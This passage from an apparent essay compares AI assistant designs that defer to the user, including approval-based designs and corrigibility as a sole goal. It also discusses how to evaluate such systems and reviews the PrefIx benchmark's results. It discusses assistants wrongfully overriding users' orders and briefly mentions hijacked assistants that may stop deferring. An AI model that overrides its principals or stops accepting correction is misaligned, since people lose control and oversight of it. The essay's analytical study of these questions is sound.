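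An assistant that always waits for approval can still leave the person worse off, as Nayebi shows. The paper's proof that the person benefits on average assumes that she refuses every plan she expects to be worse than switching the assistant off. People who approve most prompts without reading them don't meet that condition. Nayebi also acknowledges that the design isn't ready to use with current language models. If someone hacks the assistant and changes its objectives, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop deferring, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

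People who like to choose would do well under this design, because they see and decide on each proposal. It leaves people who would rather not choose worse off. If a woman's K is −2, she loses those 2 units with each approval, plus 0.5 for the interruption, and nothing the assistant learns about her can remove either loss. A designer could define an action broadly, such as "arrange this month's trips", so that one approval covers many bookings. She would then make fewer decisions, but she would be approving flights she hasn't seen.

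A more radical approach makes correctability the assistant's only goal. The assistant has no task of its own to weigh against deference, and it obeys the person because her orders are one way she fixes its mistakes. If she told it to book the 6:10, it might point out that the ticket is non-refundable and then book it. It would also shut down on command, because a faulty assistant does less damage once it is off.

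Giving the assistant the single goal of keeping the person able to correct it is attractive because the designer has no weights to balance and no other objective gives the assistant a motive to get around her. The goal might also survive small errors better than a long list of rules, if training can instil it at all. But nobody has precisely defined what keeps a person able to correct a machine, so it is hard to verify that training has worked. Such an assistant also has no separate concern for her welfare. It would try to keep her safe and well informed because she can't correct it otherwise, but her enjoyment of the trip would matter only as far as she had given orders about it.

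Someone who dislikes choosing could tell this assistant to ask less, and it should comply. But its goal would still give it a reason to keep her involved, and it would respond to a vague order such as "book me something nice" by asking what she means. She might have to manage it for some time before it left her alone.

Both designs give up part of the benefit of learning K so that the person keeps her say even if the estimate of K is wrong. This is worthwhile when a wrongful override would be serious, but for a choice like which printer paper to buy, it mostly produces unnecessary prompts.

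### How to judge a system

A designer who lets an assistant learn K needs to know whether it serves people better than one that just obeys orders. The average error is a poor guide. Suppose one system gets a tenth of everyone's orders wrong, while another gets every order right for 90 users in 100 and every order wrong for the other ten. Both have an average error of 10 per cent, but the second is useless to ten people. Partial pooling makes such concentrated errors more likely, because it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the group average. Developers should report errors for each person, including the worst-served tenth, and check separately how the system treats people who would rather not choose.

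They should also count wrongful overrides separately from needless questions. With the values used above, ten needless questions cause a user a loss of 5 units, while ten wrongful overrides of someone whose K is 8 cause a loss of 50. A single error rate would treat the two as equal. It would also not show whether a system had reduced its questions by overriding people more often.

Another test is whether the assistant responds immediately to a changed setting. When a user who has long delegated decisions switches to "always follow my orders", the assistant should obey her next order. If it needs several more orders before it stops overriding her, it is treating the setting as evidence. The test should also include a user who has always kept control and now asks for fewer questions.

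*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers part of this problem by testing whether AI agents adapt to how a user likes to interact. A language model plays a user with one of 31 preferences, such as confirming each action, confirming actions in groups, or having the agent act silently. Other preferences are for the agent to take the initiative or to wait for a go-ahead. The simulated user never states its preference, so the agent has to infer it from the user's reactions.

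The researchers ran four models from 2025, with and without a sample of earlier conversation to learn the preference from. The same four models then rated how well each agent's behaviour fitted the user, from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined their ratings.

| Model | Without history | With history | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.14 | 4.15 | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.93 | 22.4% |
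| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.98 | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 4.1% |
| Average | 3.28 | 3.88 | 18.5% |

The agents improved most on preferences about transparency, such as whether to explain which tool they were using. They improved less in the category that includes initiative, which is closer to the wish for control. Li and colleagues suggest that such preferences are harder to satisfy because they affect the agent's whole way of working, not just one step.

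Some of the improvement may not come from learning about the user. The agents that saw the history also received different instructions, which warned them that using the tools for interacting with the user unnecessarily would count against them. The other agents were warned only about failing to use those tools. An agent could have raised its score by following the better instructions, even if it ignored the history. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same instructions and vary only the history.

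The ratings are reasonably sound. Five volunteers scored 20 of the interactions, and their average scores for preference alignment correlated at 0.75 with the models' scores. But there were only about nine test cases per preference, too few to say much about any one preference. Each simulated user also had a single preference that never changed, whereas a real person may want to be asked before a flight is booked but not before printer paper is ordered.

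PrefIx could support the stricter tests with some changes. Halfway through a test, a researcher could switch a simulated user's preference from silent execution to confirming each action, then count the actions the agent takes without permission. Giving the user different preferences for different tasks would show whether the agent applies its estimate from one task to others where it doesn't hold. The final trials would still need real users, because a simulated user doesn't get tired of answering questions and loses nothing when the agent books the wrong flight.
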